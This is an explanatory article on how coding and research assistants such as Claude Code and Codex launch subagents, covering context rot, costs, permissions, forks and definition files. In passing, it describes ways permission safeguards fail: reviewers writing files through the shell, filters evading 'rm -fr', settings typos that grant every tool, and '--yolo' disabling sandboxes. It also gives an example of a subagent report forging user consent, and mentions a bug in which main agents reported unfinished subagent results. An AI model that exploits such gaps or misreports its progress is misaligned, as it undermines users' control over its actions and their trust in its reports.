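# Subagents in coding and research assistants: how they are launched, what they cost and what they change

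## What a subagent is and why assistants use them

A subagent is a separate run of a language model that an AI assistant starts to handle part of a task. It works in its own conversation, with tools such as file search or a web browser, and sends back a short message when it finishes. The coding assistants Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, both have subagents, as do many of their competitors. Research assistants use subagents to run several lines of search at once.

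### Tokens, context and the tool loop

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred English words make about 133 tokens. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000 tokens, the context window of Claude Opus 4.5 at 200,000 and that of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1.05 million.

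A model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called a harness (e.g. Claude Code or Codex), supplies tools, permissions and standing instructions, and runs a loop. The harness sends the model the instructions and the user's request, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. A model working in such a loop is called an agent.

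Everything the agent has read stays in the conversation, which is sent to the model again as input at every step. Belcak and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 on 500 real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark without removing anything from the conversation. The average conversation ended at 48,000 tokens, but the input across all steps added up to about 880,000 tokens per issue. Most of these were cached tokens, which the provider has already processed and stored and charges for at a reduced rate.

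When a conversation nears the limit, harnesses usually compact it by having the model write a summary and continue from there. The baseline in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) did this at 80% of the limit and kept only the first instructions and the ten latest events word for word. Compaction loses information. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web search in which a summary made at a fixed interval dropped four facts the agent had already verified, so the model had to guess. Delegation addresses the same problem earlier by keeping bulky material out of the conversation.

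### One failing test

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant why a login test fails. The main agent, which is the one the user talks to, could search the code itself, but it calls a tool that starts a second agent, the subagent. It sends the subagent a task message, called the brief, with instructions to find out why the test fails, change nothing, and reply with the cause and the line. The brief also names the folder that probably contains the login code. The subagent opens forty files, runs the test twice and follows one wrong lead. In its final message, called the report, it explains that the server rejects the test's login token as expired because line 88 of the session file reads the lifetime in the settings, 15 minutes, as 15 milliseconds. It adds that no other code uses that setting.

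Only those three sentences enter the main conversation. At 2,000 tokens a file, the forty files would have taken up 80,000 tokens there, and thirty further steps would have sent them through the model again each time, adding 2.4 million tokens. The subagent still had to read the files, and that reading has to be paid for. If the third sentence is wrong, nothing in the main agent's context will show it.

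Real cases follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. OCDevel, a tutorial site, cites a walkthrough by Anthropic in which a subagent read about 6,100 tokens of files and returned 420. In *Subagents*, the programmer Simon Willison published a brief that Claude Code wrote for a subagent after he asked for a change to how his website displays edits. The brief listed the templates, Python code, JavaScript and styling to find, the folders to check and some keywords to try. The subagent reported the function responsible, its file and its line numbers, and the main agent, which had paused while the subagent worked, could start editing.

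The subagent in the login example began with a fresh context, which didn't include the earlier conversation. A subagent in Claude Code normally starts with its own instructions, its tool definitions and the project's instruction file. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the brief is normally the only way the main agent passes information to the subagent, so it has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. A fork is a subagent that instead starts with a copy of the main agent's whole conversation. It needs little briefing, but it also inherits every false assumption and outdated detail in that conversation, which makes it a poor choice for an independent review.

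### The reasons vendors give

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and OpenAI's *Subagents* overlap heavily, and both list the benefit shown in the login example first. Search results, logs and stack traces stay in the subagent's context window, which leaves the main agent's window for requirements, decisions and the final result.

Subagents can also save time, because several can work at once if their tasks don't depend on each other. In its developer guide, Anthropic gives the example of a code review split among a style checker, a security scanner and a test-coverage checker. It claims that this cuts the time from minutes to seconds, but gives no measurement. OpenAI recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts.

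A harness can also give a subagent fewer tools than the main agent has. A reviewer that can search and read files but not write to them cannot damage the code it reviews. This protection depends on the whole tool list, because a subagent without an editor can often still change files through the command line.

A subagent can also save money by running on a smaller model, which may be enough for scanning files. But in Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs on the main conversation's model unless someone picks another, and OpenAI warns that runs with subagents consume more tokens than comparable single-agent runs.

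Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* adds fresh review as another use, because a subagent that never saw the discussion can review the code without the assumptions that went into it. Willison is less enthusiastic about specialist subagents. He thinks a main agent can debug or review its own work perfectly well as long as it has tokens to spare, and that the main value of subagents is protecting its context. If he is right, the case for subagents depends largely on how much a cluttered context harms the main agent's work.

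### Context rot

That harm is usually called context rot, a decline in performance as a conversation fills with less relevant text. The search-database company Chroma coined the term in 2025. According to the annotated talk in hamel.dev's *P6*, Chroma tested 18 leading models and found them less reliable as their inputs grew. Chroma also argued that the popular "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one planted sentence in a long text, understates the problem because matching words is easier than most real work.

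On retrieval alone, the best models have since nearly closed the gap. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million. But finding a fact is different from working with it, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a set reliability on a given kind of work. A model may retrieve one fact at 128,000 tokens but have a much shorter effective context for a code change that depends on how several files relate.

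What fills the context seems to matter more than how long it is. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "the secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of equal length and varied only the filler. With neutral filler, a model of 1.5 billion parameters still answered at least 96% of questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. With filler made of similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11% and 21%. The explanation lies in how models distribute attention. If *A* is the share that goes to the needed passage, then

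$$A = \frac{\exp(s_0)}{\exp(s_0) + \exp(s_1) + \dots + \exp(s_n)}$$

*s*₀ is the score the model gives that passage, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores of everything else in the context. Because the scores are exponents, a few near-copies of the passage add far more to the denominator than a thousand irrelevant tokens do. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/*A* accounted for 35% to 58% of the variance in the models' loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length accounted for 2% to 8%.

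Liu's main experiments used one artificial task and models of at most three billion parameters, so the numbers do not carry over to a frontier model. The pattern does fit what piles up in a debugging session, such as outdated versions of a file the agent has since edited, or abandoned guesses about the cause of a bug. A subagent keeps these rivals out of the main conversation. (A mistaken report puts one in.)

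*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on long, realistic research questions. The models tended to give up, or to submit wrong answers they had themselves marked as uncertain, well before their context windows were full. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, more than half of the attempts by Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 ended this way, and telling the models to keep searching changed almost nothing. The paper then compared seven remedies on these two models. Subagents worked best for Qwen3.5, raising its average accuracy over three benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%. They helped GLM-4.7 the least of the seven, raising its accuracy from 51.8% to 57.5%, while plain summarising raised it to 60.4%. The gains also came with more searching, as Qwen3.5 went from 22 tool calls per question to 57 on BrowseComp.

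Some of what people call context rot may instead be errors compounding over many steps. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine models carry out chains of dependent steps, such as keeping a ledger, and found that success fell with the number of steps. Shortening the context made the fall steeper. *ProgramDistill* (2026) reports a compatible result for coding, where scores dropped as tasks required more repairs that build on one another, even among runs with similar context lengths. If long tasks fail because errors compound, a clean context window will not prevent those failures, and each handover adds a step at which something can go wrong.

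Mittal tested older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on artificial tasks. Newer models perform much better with a short memory. Belcak and colleagues made Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compact their history repeatedly, with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Across six benchmarks of long tasks, accuracy stayed between 3.7 points below and 5.6 points above the results with full history. When the material itself was long, agents that searched it and read excerpts scored up to 40 points higher than agents that loaded all of it, and never more than half a point lower. Weaker models were less robust, and Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53% to under 4% on SWE-bench Verified at the tightest limit, mostly because its wordy output left too little room to make progress.

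A strong model can evidently keep working from a short, well-chosen statement of where things stand, and delegating to a subagent relies on that. But Belcak and colleagues got their results with a single agent, so although context rot is a good reason to keep a context clean, subagents are only one way to do it.

### Arrangements that look similar

Separate sessions can also work together by sending each other messages. Anthropic introduced one version of this in Claude Code, called agent teams, alongside Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic used to distinguish subagents from agent teams by saying that subagents cannot talk to one another, but according to its current documentation, a subagent with the messaging tool can write to other named agents. A subagent still differs in that it runs inside one session, has one task, and normally reports to the agent that started it.

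In a fixed pipeline, a developer sets the order of the agents in advance, for example a planner, then a programmer, then a tester. A main agent with subagents decides as it works whether, when and what to delegate, though a user can ask it to follow a set sequence.

Sampling means giving the same whole task to many copies of a model and choosing one answer, for instance by majority vote. It is a serious alternative to subagents because both use extra computation to improve quality. Xia and colleagues found that on benchmarks where agents seldom gave up, sampling with the unsure answers filtered out could match or beat subagents and the other remedies at the same number of tool calls.

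### A short history

Claude Code offered delegation early, through a tool called Task that was later renamed Agent. In June 2025, two companies published opposite advice within days of each other. Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent directs several subagents, while Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued against dividing a task among agents that do not share their full context. Delegation then became more common. Codex made subagents generally available on 16 March 2026 after some weeks of preview, and *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (Willison, 2026) describes the pattern as widely supported among coding agents. Claude Code has since begun to let subagents start their own subagents, which Anthropic's developer guide had ruled out earlier in the year.

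## One delegation in Claude Code, from launch to report

Claude Code gets new releases every few days, and its defaults change with them. In July 2026 subagents could nest five layers deep, and Anthropic still described forks started by the model itself as experimental. By November the default limit was three layers and those forks were on by default. This section follows Anthropic's documentation as of 29 November 2026. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes the same features in version 2.1.322, as of 12 November. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed 2.1.335 as the newest version on 3 December.

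### The Agent call

In the earlier example of the failing login test, the main agent starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent, just as it calls a tool to open a file. The call contains the brief and normally the type of subagent to start, and it can set options such as the model. In the transcript, the user sees a single row with the subagent's name and a few words about its task.

The subagent's type determines its standing instructions and tools. Explore finds files and searches code with read-only tools, and the main agent sets its thoroughness to quick, medium or very thorough. Plan does similar research in plan mode, in which the main agent explores without editing and then presents a plan. General-purpose can use every tool available to subagents and suits tasks that mix searching with editing or take several dependent steps. Claude Code also has a few subagents for narrow jobs,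 such as fetching web pages, and users can define their own types.

The main agent picks a subagent type by comparing the task with each type's short description. These descriptions take up context even when no subagent runs, and Claude Code shows a warning when those added by users and plugins exceed 15,000 tokens in total. A subagent's full instructions load only when it runs, so detail belongs in the instructions rather than the description. For the login test, the main agent would probably choose general-purpose, because the subagent has to run the test and interpret the result.

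A user can also ask for a particular subagent. If the user names it in a sentence, the main agent decides whether to run it. Typing @ and picking the subagent from a list is a stronger request. In July Anthropic wrote that this guarantees the subagent runs, but it now says only that this tells Claude to run it. With both methods, the main agent writes the brief, so the user's own words may not reach the subagent.

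### What the subagent starts with

Claude Code assembles the subagent's context before its first step. What goes in depends on the type:

| | Ordinary subagent | Explore and Plan | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its own | Its own | The main agent's |
| Brief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project instruction files | Yes | No | Yes, with the copied conversation |
| Git status | New snapshot | No | The main agent's |
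| Preloaded skills | Those in its definition | None | None of its own |
| Earlier conversation and files already read | No | No | Yes |

An ordinary subagent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context, contains the text in its own definition plus a few facts about its surroundings, such as the working directory. It doesn't include the system prompt that Claude Code gives the main agent, so a subagent with three lines of instructions won't necessarily share the main agent's working habits.

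Project instruction files, usually named CLAUDE.md, record a team's conventions. An ordinary subagent gets the same files as the main agent, at every level from the organisation's rules to the user's personal ones. It also gets the Git status, which shows the branch, the changed files and recent commits. Claude Code now takes this snapshot when the subagent starts. In July it passed on the snapshot from the start of the main session, which could be hours old. Skills are packaged instructions for a recurring procedure. A subagent's definition can name up to 32 skills to load in full, and the subagent can open others as it works.

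The subagent does not receive the earlier conversation, the skills the main agent has already opened, the user's chosen output style, or the notes the main agent keeps between sessions. If the user mentioned earlier that the login tests need a local database running, the subagent has that information only if the brief or a project file includes it. The size of the subagent's context window depends on its own model, so a long log given to a smaller model may also have to fit in a smaller window.

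Explore and Plan start without project instructions and Git status to keep them fast and cheap. Anthropic argues that most rules don't need to reach them, because the main agent still has the rules when it reads the results. But a rule about the search itself may need repeating in the brief. For example, if CLAUDE.md contains a rule to ignore the `vendor/` folder, an Explore subagent may well search it unless the brief repeats the rule. Instruction files inside a subfolder do load once the subagent works with files there. Users can make their own subagents skip the project instructions too with the `omitClaudeMd` setting, but those subagents still get the Git status.

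Soldani warns that a fresh subagent is not independent of the main agent. The two normally read the same project instructions, use the same credentials and run on the same model. If a bad rule in CLAUDE.md led to a bug, a subagent reviewing the code will have read that rule too.

### Model, tools and permissions

Several settings can name the subagent's model. Claude Code uses the first it finds in this order:

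1. the model the main agent names in the Agent call
2. the model in the subagent's definition
3. the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL`
4. the model of the conversation that starts the subagent

The main agent can therefore override the user's choice in the definition. According to Soldani, the environment variable took precedence until version 2.1.251, so a team that set it to the small model Haiku in July to save money could count on Haiku for its subagents. That setting is now only a fallback, and the team has to set a second variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL_FORCE`, to get the old effect. Even then, forks stay on the model of the conversation they copy.

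The Explore subagent always ran on Haiku before version 2.1.198. It now runs on the main agent's model, except that for most users it uses Opus when the main agent runs on Fable, Anthropic's top model. To make exploration cheap again, a user can define a subagent also named Explore and set its model to Haiku. Nested subagents use the model of the subagent that started them, so everything below a Haiku reviewer runs on Haiku unless a setting names another model. Because these settings interact, the safest check is the `/tasks` command, which shows the model each running subagent is using.

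The subagent starts with the main agent's tools, including any external tools the user has connected. Claude Code then removes those that only make sense in the main conversation. The most important one it removes is the tool for asking the user a question, so a subagent with an ambiguous brief has to guess or mention the ambiguity in its report. Background subagents lose some more built-in tools but keep the ones for reading, searching, editing, running commands and using the web. A subagent's definition can narrow the set further by listing allowed tools under `tools` or forbidden ones under `disallowedTools`.

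Permissions work differently, because the main conversation can overrule the definition. A permission mode decides which actions go ahead without a question to the user. A subagent's definition can set one, but whether it counts depends on the mode of the main conversation:

| Main conversation's mode | Subagent's mode |
|---|---|
| `default` (manual): ask the user for permission | The one in its definition, with exceptions such as `bypassPermissions` |
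| `dontAsk`: refuse anything that would need a question | The one in its definition, with the same exceptions |
| `plan`: explore without editing | `plan` |
| `acceptEdits`: accept file edits automatically | `acceptEdits` |
| `auto`: a classifier reviews actions in place of the user | `auto` |
| `bypassPermissions`: skip permission prompts | `bypassPermissions` |

A subagent with no mode in its definition inherits the mode of the main conversation. Soldani notes that terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283, unless the user or the organisation changes that default. So in an ordinary session, a definition that puts a reviewer in plan mode has no effect. The tool list is the stronger safeguard, because a subagent without an editing tool cannot call one in any mode.

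### A definition file for a reviewer

A user-defined subagent is a text file with settings at the top and a system prompt below. This one describes a reviewer for finished code changes. The notes after the # signs are comments, which Claude Code ignores:

```markdown
---
name: change-reviewer
description: Checks a finished code change for bugs   # the main agent picks by this
tools: Read, Grep, Glob   # read and search only: no editor, no shell, no Agent tool
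model: inherit            # same model as the main agent
maxTurns: 25              # stop after 25 rounds and return what there is
---

Someone else wrote the change you are about to read.
For every bug, give the file, the line and an input that triggers it.
If you find none, list what you checked.
```

Everyone who works on the project can use the file if it is saved in the project's `.claude/agents/` folder. If it is saved in the `.claude/agents/` folder in a user's home directory, it applies to all of that user's projects. Only the name and description are required.

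The `tools` line makes this reviewer read-only. Anthropic's sample reviewer also lists Bash, the tool for running shell commands, because its first instruction is to run `git diff` to see what changed. On 23 November the documentation called that sample read-only. By 29 November Anthropic had corrected this and added that the reviewer can change files through Bash. For example, `git checkout` can discard uncommitted edits. But a reviewer without a shell cannot produce the diff itself, so the main agent has to name the changed files in the brief or save the diff where the reviewer can read it.

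A compromise is to keep the shell and add a hook, a script that runs before each command and can block it. Anthropic's example is a database subagent whose hook rejects any command containing words such as INSERT or DELETE. Soldani regards such filters as only a second line of defence. A filter that blocks `rm -rf` misses the equivalent `rm -fr`. If the hook itself fails, for instance because of a mistyped path, Claude Code still runs the command by default.

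Small mistakes in the file can also undo the protection. Claude Code silently ignores settings it does not recognise, so a reviewer with `tool:` instead of `tools:` gets every tool a subagent can have. Turning on the `memory` setting, which lets a subagent keep notes between sessions, also gives it the tools to write and edit files. If the `tools` list includes Agent, the reviewer can delegate work to another subagent that can edit files.

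### While the subagent runs

By default the subagent starts in the background, so the main agent can carry on with other work and the user can keep typing. In the example that Willison published, the main agent paused until the report arrived. In current terminal, VS Code and desktop sessions, the main agent can't choose to wait unless fork mode, described below, is turned off. In runs that a script starts without a user present, it can still wait when it needs the result before continuing.

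If the user asks how the search is going, the main agent should answer that the subagent is still running. Before version 2.1.211, the main agent sometimes reported results for a subagent that had not finished.

When a background subagent needs permission for an action, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name. The user can approve it, or press Esc to refuse that one action while the subagent carries on. An approval that lasts for the rest of the session covers the whole session, including the main agent. For example, a user who lets a test-running subagent install packages for the rest of the session also lets the main agent install them.

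Both the user and the main agent can send the subagent corrections while it works. Anthropic (2026) lists two related changes in its November changelog. Messages now reach a running subagent sooner, because the command the subagent is waiting for moves to the background. Shell commands that take longer than three minutes also move to the background, so that the subagent's cached tokens do not expire before the command finishes.

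A subagent works in the same folder as the main agent unless the definition or the call specifies a worktree. With `isolation: worktree`, Claude Code creates a temporary copy of the repository for the subagent and deletes the copy afterwards if the subagent changed nothing. Commands that would run in the main copy fail with an error. Claude Code also refuses a Bash command unless its text shows that any Git operation in it will stay inside the worktree.

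A new worktree normally copies the repository's default branch, not the main agent's current state. If the main agent has just fixed the login bug on a feature branch, a reviewer in a new worktree sees the code with the bug still in it. A worktree suits a subagent that builds something separate, but reviewing work in progress requires changing the starting point first. Starting several subagents in worktrees at once could also fail until recently, and Releasebot lists a fix in version 2.1.335.

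### The report and what happens after it

When the subagent finishes, Claude Code scans its report for text that imitates instructions, then delivers the report to the main agent in a notification. In a header, Claude Code identifies the report as a subagent's output and tells the main agent that any approval in it does not carry the user's authority. If the report includes the sentence "the user has agreed to delete the old tokens", the main agent should not take that as consent.

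The rest of the subagent's conversation stays out of the main agent's context, but Claude Code saves it in a separate file on the user's machine. It keeps the file for 30 days by default, even if the main conversation is compacted in the meantime. The user can open the subagent's conversation from the `/tasks` list. In the login example, the user could check there whether the subagent really searched for other code that uses the setting, as the third sentence of its report implies.

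The main agent usually also receives an ID for the finished subagent. It can resume that subagent by sending a message to the ID with the SendMessage tool, whereas another Agent call would start a new one. The resumed subagent has its whole history, including every tool result and its own reasoning. Suppose the user now asks whether 15 minutes is also the right lifetime for the mobile login. The resumed subagent still has the forty files (80,000 tokens) in its context, unless compaction has removed some. A new subagent would have to find and read the relevant files again.

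A resumed subagent's history also includes any wrong lead it followed and any assumptions it made, so a second opinion calls for a new subagent. Explore and Plan can finish without returning an ID, so general-purpose is the better type for work that may need a follow-up. If a subagent stops at its `maxTurns` limit, Claude Code marks the report as partial, and the main agent can resume the subagent. If the user stops a subagent by hand, only the user can restart it at first.

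### How many subagents can run

Subagents can start other subagents. A reviewer might start one checker for every bug it suspects. By default, nesting stops at the third layer below the main conversation, where subagents don't get the Agent tool and have to do the work themselves. The variable `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` changes the limit, and a value of 1 turns nesting off. In a terminal session, each subagent waits for the ones it started, and only those in the first layer report to the main agent. A line number found in the third layer therefore reaches the main agent through three reports, each written by a model that could garble it or leave it out.

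By default, at most 20 subagents can run at once, and users can raise or lower this limit. When the limit is reached, any further Agent call fails until a place is free, and the model receives an error with an instruction not to retry. Resumed subagents and forks that the user starts by hand count toward the limit but can exceed it. Claude Code does not enforce the limit when the ultracode setting is on.

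Claude Code doesn't cap the total number of subagents in a session. Running twenty at a time could add up to hundreds in a day, and all their requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation.

### Forks

A fork copies the main agent's system prompt, tools and model as well as the conversation. The user can start one by typing `/subtask` and a task, for example to have it write tests for a change while work on the change continues. In fork mode, the main agent can also start forks on its own. Fork mode has been on by default in the terminal since version 2.1.232 and more widely since 2.1.302.

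Forks can be cheap because the provider can reuse cached tokens when a new request begins exactly like an earlier one. A fork's first request begins with the main agent's whole context, so most of its tokens are already cached. An ordinary subagent has a different system prompt and different tools, so it starts its own cache. At the nesting limit, other subagents lose the Agent tool, but a fork keeps it in its list even though calling it only produces an error, probably because the beginning of the request has to stay identical.

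Anthropic states that a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task depends on the main conversation's background. But a fork sends the copied conversation again at every step. If the main conversation has 100,000 tokens, a fork that takes thirty steps reads 3 million tokens, mostly cached, plus anything it finds itself. A fresh subagent makes more sense for the login test, which needs only two sentences of background.

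Soldani's main worry about fork mode is that a user who asks for a review of finished work may get it from a copy of the conversation that produced the work. Soldani therefore recommends defining a reviewer, calling it with an @-mention, and confirming from its output that it started fresh. Users who don't want the main agent to create any forks can add `Agent(fork)` to the list of denied permissions, which leaves every other type of subagent available.

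## How other products and open frameworks launch subagents

Every harness with subagents has to settle the questions that Claude Code's settings answer. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, offer a compact way to compare the answers. They describe any agent by four parts:

$$\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$$

*I* is the instruction, which includes the objective and what counts as success. *C* is the context the agent starts with, *T* is its set of tools, and *M* is the model it runs on. In the login example, *I* was to find out why the test fails and change nothing. *C* included the name of the likely folder, *T* included the tools for reading files and running tests, and *M* was the model specified in the settings.

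Ruan and colleagues argue that most systems leave some of these parts fixed. Some start a copy of the same agent with a clean context, so only *I* and *C* change from task to task. Others offer roles that a person has defined in advance. The paper puts Claude Code in this second group, which is no longer quite accurate because Claude Code's main agent can name a different model in each call. In AORCHESTRA, the system they built, the main agent chooses all four parts for every subtask. It can't open a file or run a test itself, because it has only two actions. Delegate(Φ) starts a subagent, and Finish(*y*) ends the run with the answer *y*. Each subagent returns a short summary, any relevant files or references, and error messages or logs if it failed.

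The results depended on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, AORCHESTRA solved 52.9% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, compared with 34.3% for the best other harness. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it scored 76% on SWE-bench Verified, while Mini-SWE, a minimal harness, scored 84%. Because the entire harness changes in these comparisons, they don't isolate the benefit of letting the main agent choose all four parts. The four parts are still useful for comparing products, which mostly give the main agent less freedom.

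### When Codex delegates

According to OpenAI's documentation in May 2026, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them, with an instruction such as "use one agent per point". The user therefore decided whether a task was worth the extra tokens.

By September, OpenAI had loosened the rule so that Codex also delegates when told to by a skill or the project's AGENTS.md file, its counterpart to CLAUDE.md. A team can write in AGENTS.md that every finished change gets a separate reviewer, instead of asking each time. But a developer who downloads that project also gets and pays for the reviewers without having asked for them.

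The Ultra setting combines the highest reasoning effort with permission to delegate without being asked when parallel agents would clearly improve speed or quality. OpenAI offers it only for some accounts and models. It is also available in ChatGPT Work, where subagents run in OpenAI's hosted environment, not on the user's machine. At the other levels, ChatGPT Work users have to ask for delegation.

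### Codex's types and definition files

Codex has three built-in subagent types. `explorer` mostly reads code, `worker` implements changes and fixes bugs, and `default` is the general-purpose fallback. When the feature came out, Willison could not tell how `worker` differed from `default`. He guessed from one example that `worker` was meant for large numbers of small tasks.

That example was an experimental batch tool, which OpenAI still documented in May. The user supplied a table with one row per task, such as one for each component of a website. Codex started a worker for each row and collected the results in a second table. Each worker had to report exactly once, and Codex marked a row with an error if its worker stopped without reporting. A fixed output format made it easy to spot missing answers. OpenAI had removed the tool from its page on subagents by September.

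Users can define their own types in TOML, a plain-text format for settings. A file in `.codex/agents/` applies to one project, and a file in `~/.codex/agents/` applies to all of a user's projects. The reviewer from the previous section would look like this in Codex:

```toml
name = "change_reviewer"
description = "Checks a finished code change for bugs"
model = "gpt-5.6-terra"            # a lighter model than the default
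model_reasoning_effort = "high"
sandbox_mode = "read-only"         # commands may read files but not change them
developer_instructions = """
Someone else wrote the change you are about to read.
For every bug, give the file, the line and an input that triggers it.
If you find none, list what you checked.
"""
```

The file that defines a Codex subagent requires only a name, a description and instructions. Codex treats the file as an extra layer of configuration for the new session, so the file can also contain most of the settings an ordinary session has.

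Unlike the tool list in Claude Code, the `sandbox_mode` line limits what this reviewer's commands can do. The reviewer keeps its shell and can run `git diff` to see the change, but it can't overwrite a file. OpenAI's examples don't always use this protection. The sample browser debugger is allowed to write to the workspace, and the only safeguard against it editing the application's code is a sentence in its instructions.

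### What a Codex subagent inherits

A Codex subagent inherits the main agent's sandbox unless its definition sets another. Choices the user makes during the session override the definition. If the user has started Codex with `--yolo`, approvals and the sandbox are switched off for the subagent too, so the reviewer above is no longer read-only. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning* concluded that a reviewer should only run under a read-only main agent.

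In a terminal session, a subagent's request for the user's approval appears with the subagent's name, even if the user is looking at the main conversation. In a run with no user present, the action that needs approval fails and the main agent gets the error.

Codex runs a subagent on the model named in its definition file. If the file doesn't name one, Codex uses the model named at launch or, failing that, the default in the user's configuration. If none of these is set, the subagent now gets the main agent's model and reasoning effort. In May, Codex could still choose a lighter model by itself for a simple scan. In Claude Code, the main agent's choice overrides the definition file, so a team that assigns a cheap model to a reviewer can rely on that setting more in Codex.

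When GPT-5.6 came out, users reported in the forum thread that the main agent could no longer choose a subagent's type, model or effort, because the tool for starting subagents accepted only a task name, a message and a setting for how much history to copy. One user found that Codex had two versions of this tool and chose between them based on the main agent's model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra got the new version even when the user had switched it off, while Luna, the smallest of the three, kept the old one. Several people found workarounds, and OpenAI's September documentation describes choosing a model when launching a subagent. Anyone who relies on a cheap subagent should still check which model it ran on.

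The history setting, `fork_turns`, has larger consequences. It can copy the whole conversation, a number of recent turns or nothing. A user who read the source code with Codex's help reports in another forum thread, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, that the new version copies everything by default. A subagent launched with that default is a fork.

The thread began when a user found that 360 subagents run from one long session had consumed 2.6 times as much as 352 subagents that a family member had started from a new session on the same setup. The comparison was not controlled, and the tasks may have differed, but copying a long conversation 360 times would have that effect. Participants found no setting that changes the default. They recommend instructing the main agent to start subagents with `fork_turns` set to `none` unless the task needs the history.

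Trellis, an open-source project that supplies instruction files for coding agents, reports that a forked subagent can end up waiting for itself. Trellis's instructions tell the main agent to wait for the subagents it has started. A forked subagent's context can include both that rule and the main agent's calls to start subagents, so the subagent may apply the rule to itself. In one example, the wait was set to eight minutes. Trellis now tells the main agent always to start Codex subagents without history. The forum user believed that Codex removes tool calls from the copied history, which doesn't fit this account, so the details may vary between versions.

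Codex subagents normally share the main agent's files. According to *Codex source dive subagents*, a programmer's reading of the code, Codex builds the subagent's configuration from the main agent's current working directory, sandbox and approval policy.

### Delegation on OpenAI's servers

Developers who write their own programs instead of using Codex or Claude Code can use subagents through OpenAI's Responses API, which lets a program send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes the feature, which is in beta for the GPT-5.6 models. The developer turns it on in a request, and OpenAI's servers then start the subagents and pass messages between them.

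The main agent is named `/root`. A subagent might be named `/root/reviewer`, and its own subagent `/root/reviewer/tester`. Every agent has six actions for working with the others. It can start a subagent (`spawn_agent`), give an existing one more work (`followup_task`), send a message without starting a new turn (`send_message`), wait for an update (`wait_agent`), interrupt another agent (`interrupt_agent`) or list all agents and their current states (`list_agents`).

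In Ruan and colleagues' terms, only the instruction (*I*) and the context (*C*) can vary here. The main agent writes the instruction and uses `fork_turns` to set how much of its context to pass on, but all agents in a request have the same model and tools. OpenAI also tells each agent, in text the developer can't remove from its context, that all agents on the team are "equally intelligent and capable". A developer who wants a cheap model to scan files and a strong one to judge the results has to build that separately.

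Developers decide when the main agent launches subagents. OpenAI suggests two alternative instructions. One, close to Codex's ordinary rule, forbids subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them. The other, close to Codex's Ultra setting, encourages them whenever parallel work would noticeably improve speed or quality.

By default, up to three subagents can be active at once across all layers. There is no fixed limit on the number of layers or the total number of subagents in a run, and the usual setting for capping tool calls doesn't work with this feature. A run can therefore become long and expensive even if it stays within the three-subagent limit.

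OpenAI's servers handle the delegation, but the developer's program must run any functions the developer has defined, such as a query to a company database. Any agent in the tree can request these functions. If the program uses ordinary web requests (HTTP), it can return a result only when every active agent has finished or is waiting for a function. A subagent that needs a one-second query may therefore have to wait minutes for another subagent to finish reading. With a WebSocket, a connection that stays open, the program can return each result immediately. OpenAI recommends WebSockets for long runs and for runs with many tool calls.

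The feature makes delegated work hard to check because OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents, including the brief. The program can identify each message's sender and recipient, but if a subagent returns something irrelevant, the developer can't read the brief to find out whether it caused the problem.

A second OpenAI service, the Agents API, keeps a clearer record of what subagents do. It saves each subagent's history, and the developer can look up which agent ran a given command. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* presents the service as a hosted version of the Codex harness. The service's *Multi-agent* guide has the same title as the one for the Responses API, but the rules are different. Up to six subagents run at once by default, and they share the main agent's files. They inherit external tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, along with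 the credentials for those tools, but they cannot call functions that run in the developer's own program.

### Gemini CLI, Cursor, Copilot and Kimi Code

Google added subagents to Gemini CLI, its coding assistant for the terminal, in April 2026, according to InfoQ's *Subagents in Gemini CLI Enable Task Delegation and Parallel Agent Workflows* (2026). Gemini CLI stopped serving personal accounts on 18 June, and Google directs those users to its Antigravity products, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Companies with Standard or Enterprise licences and customers with paid API keys still have access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

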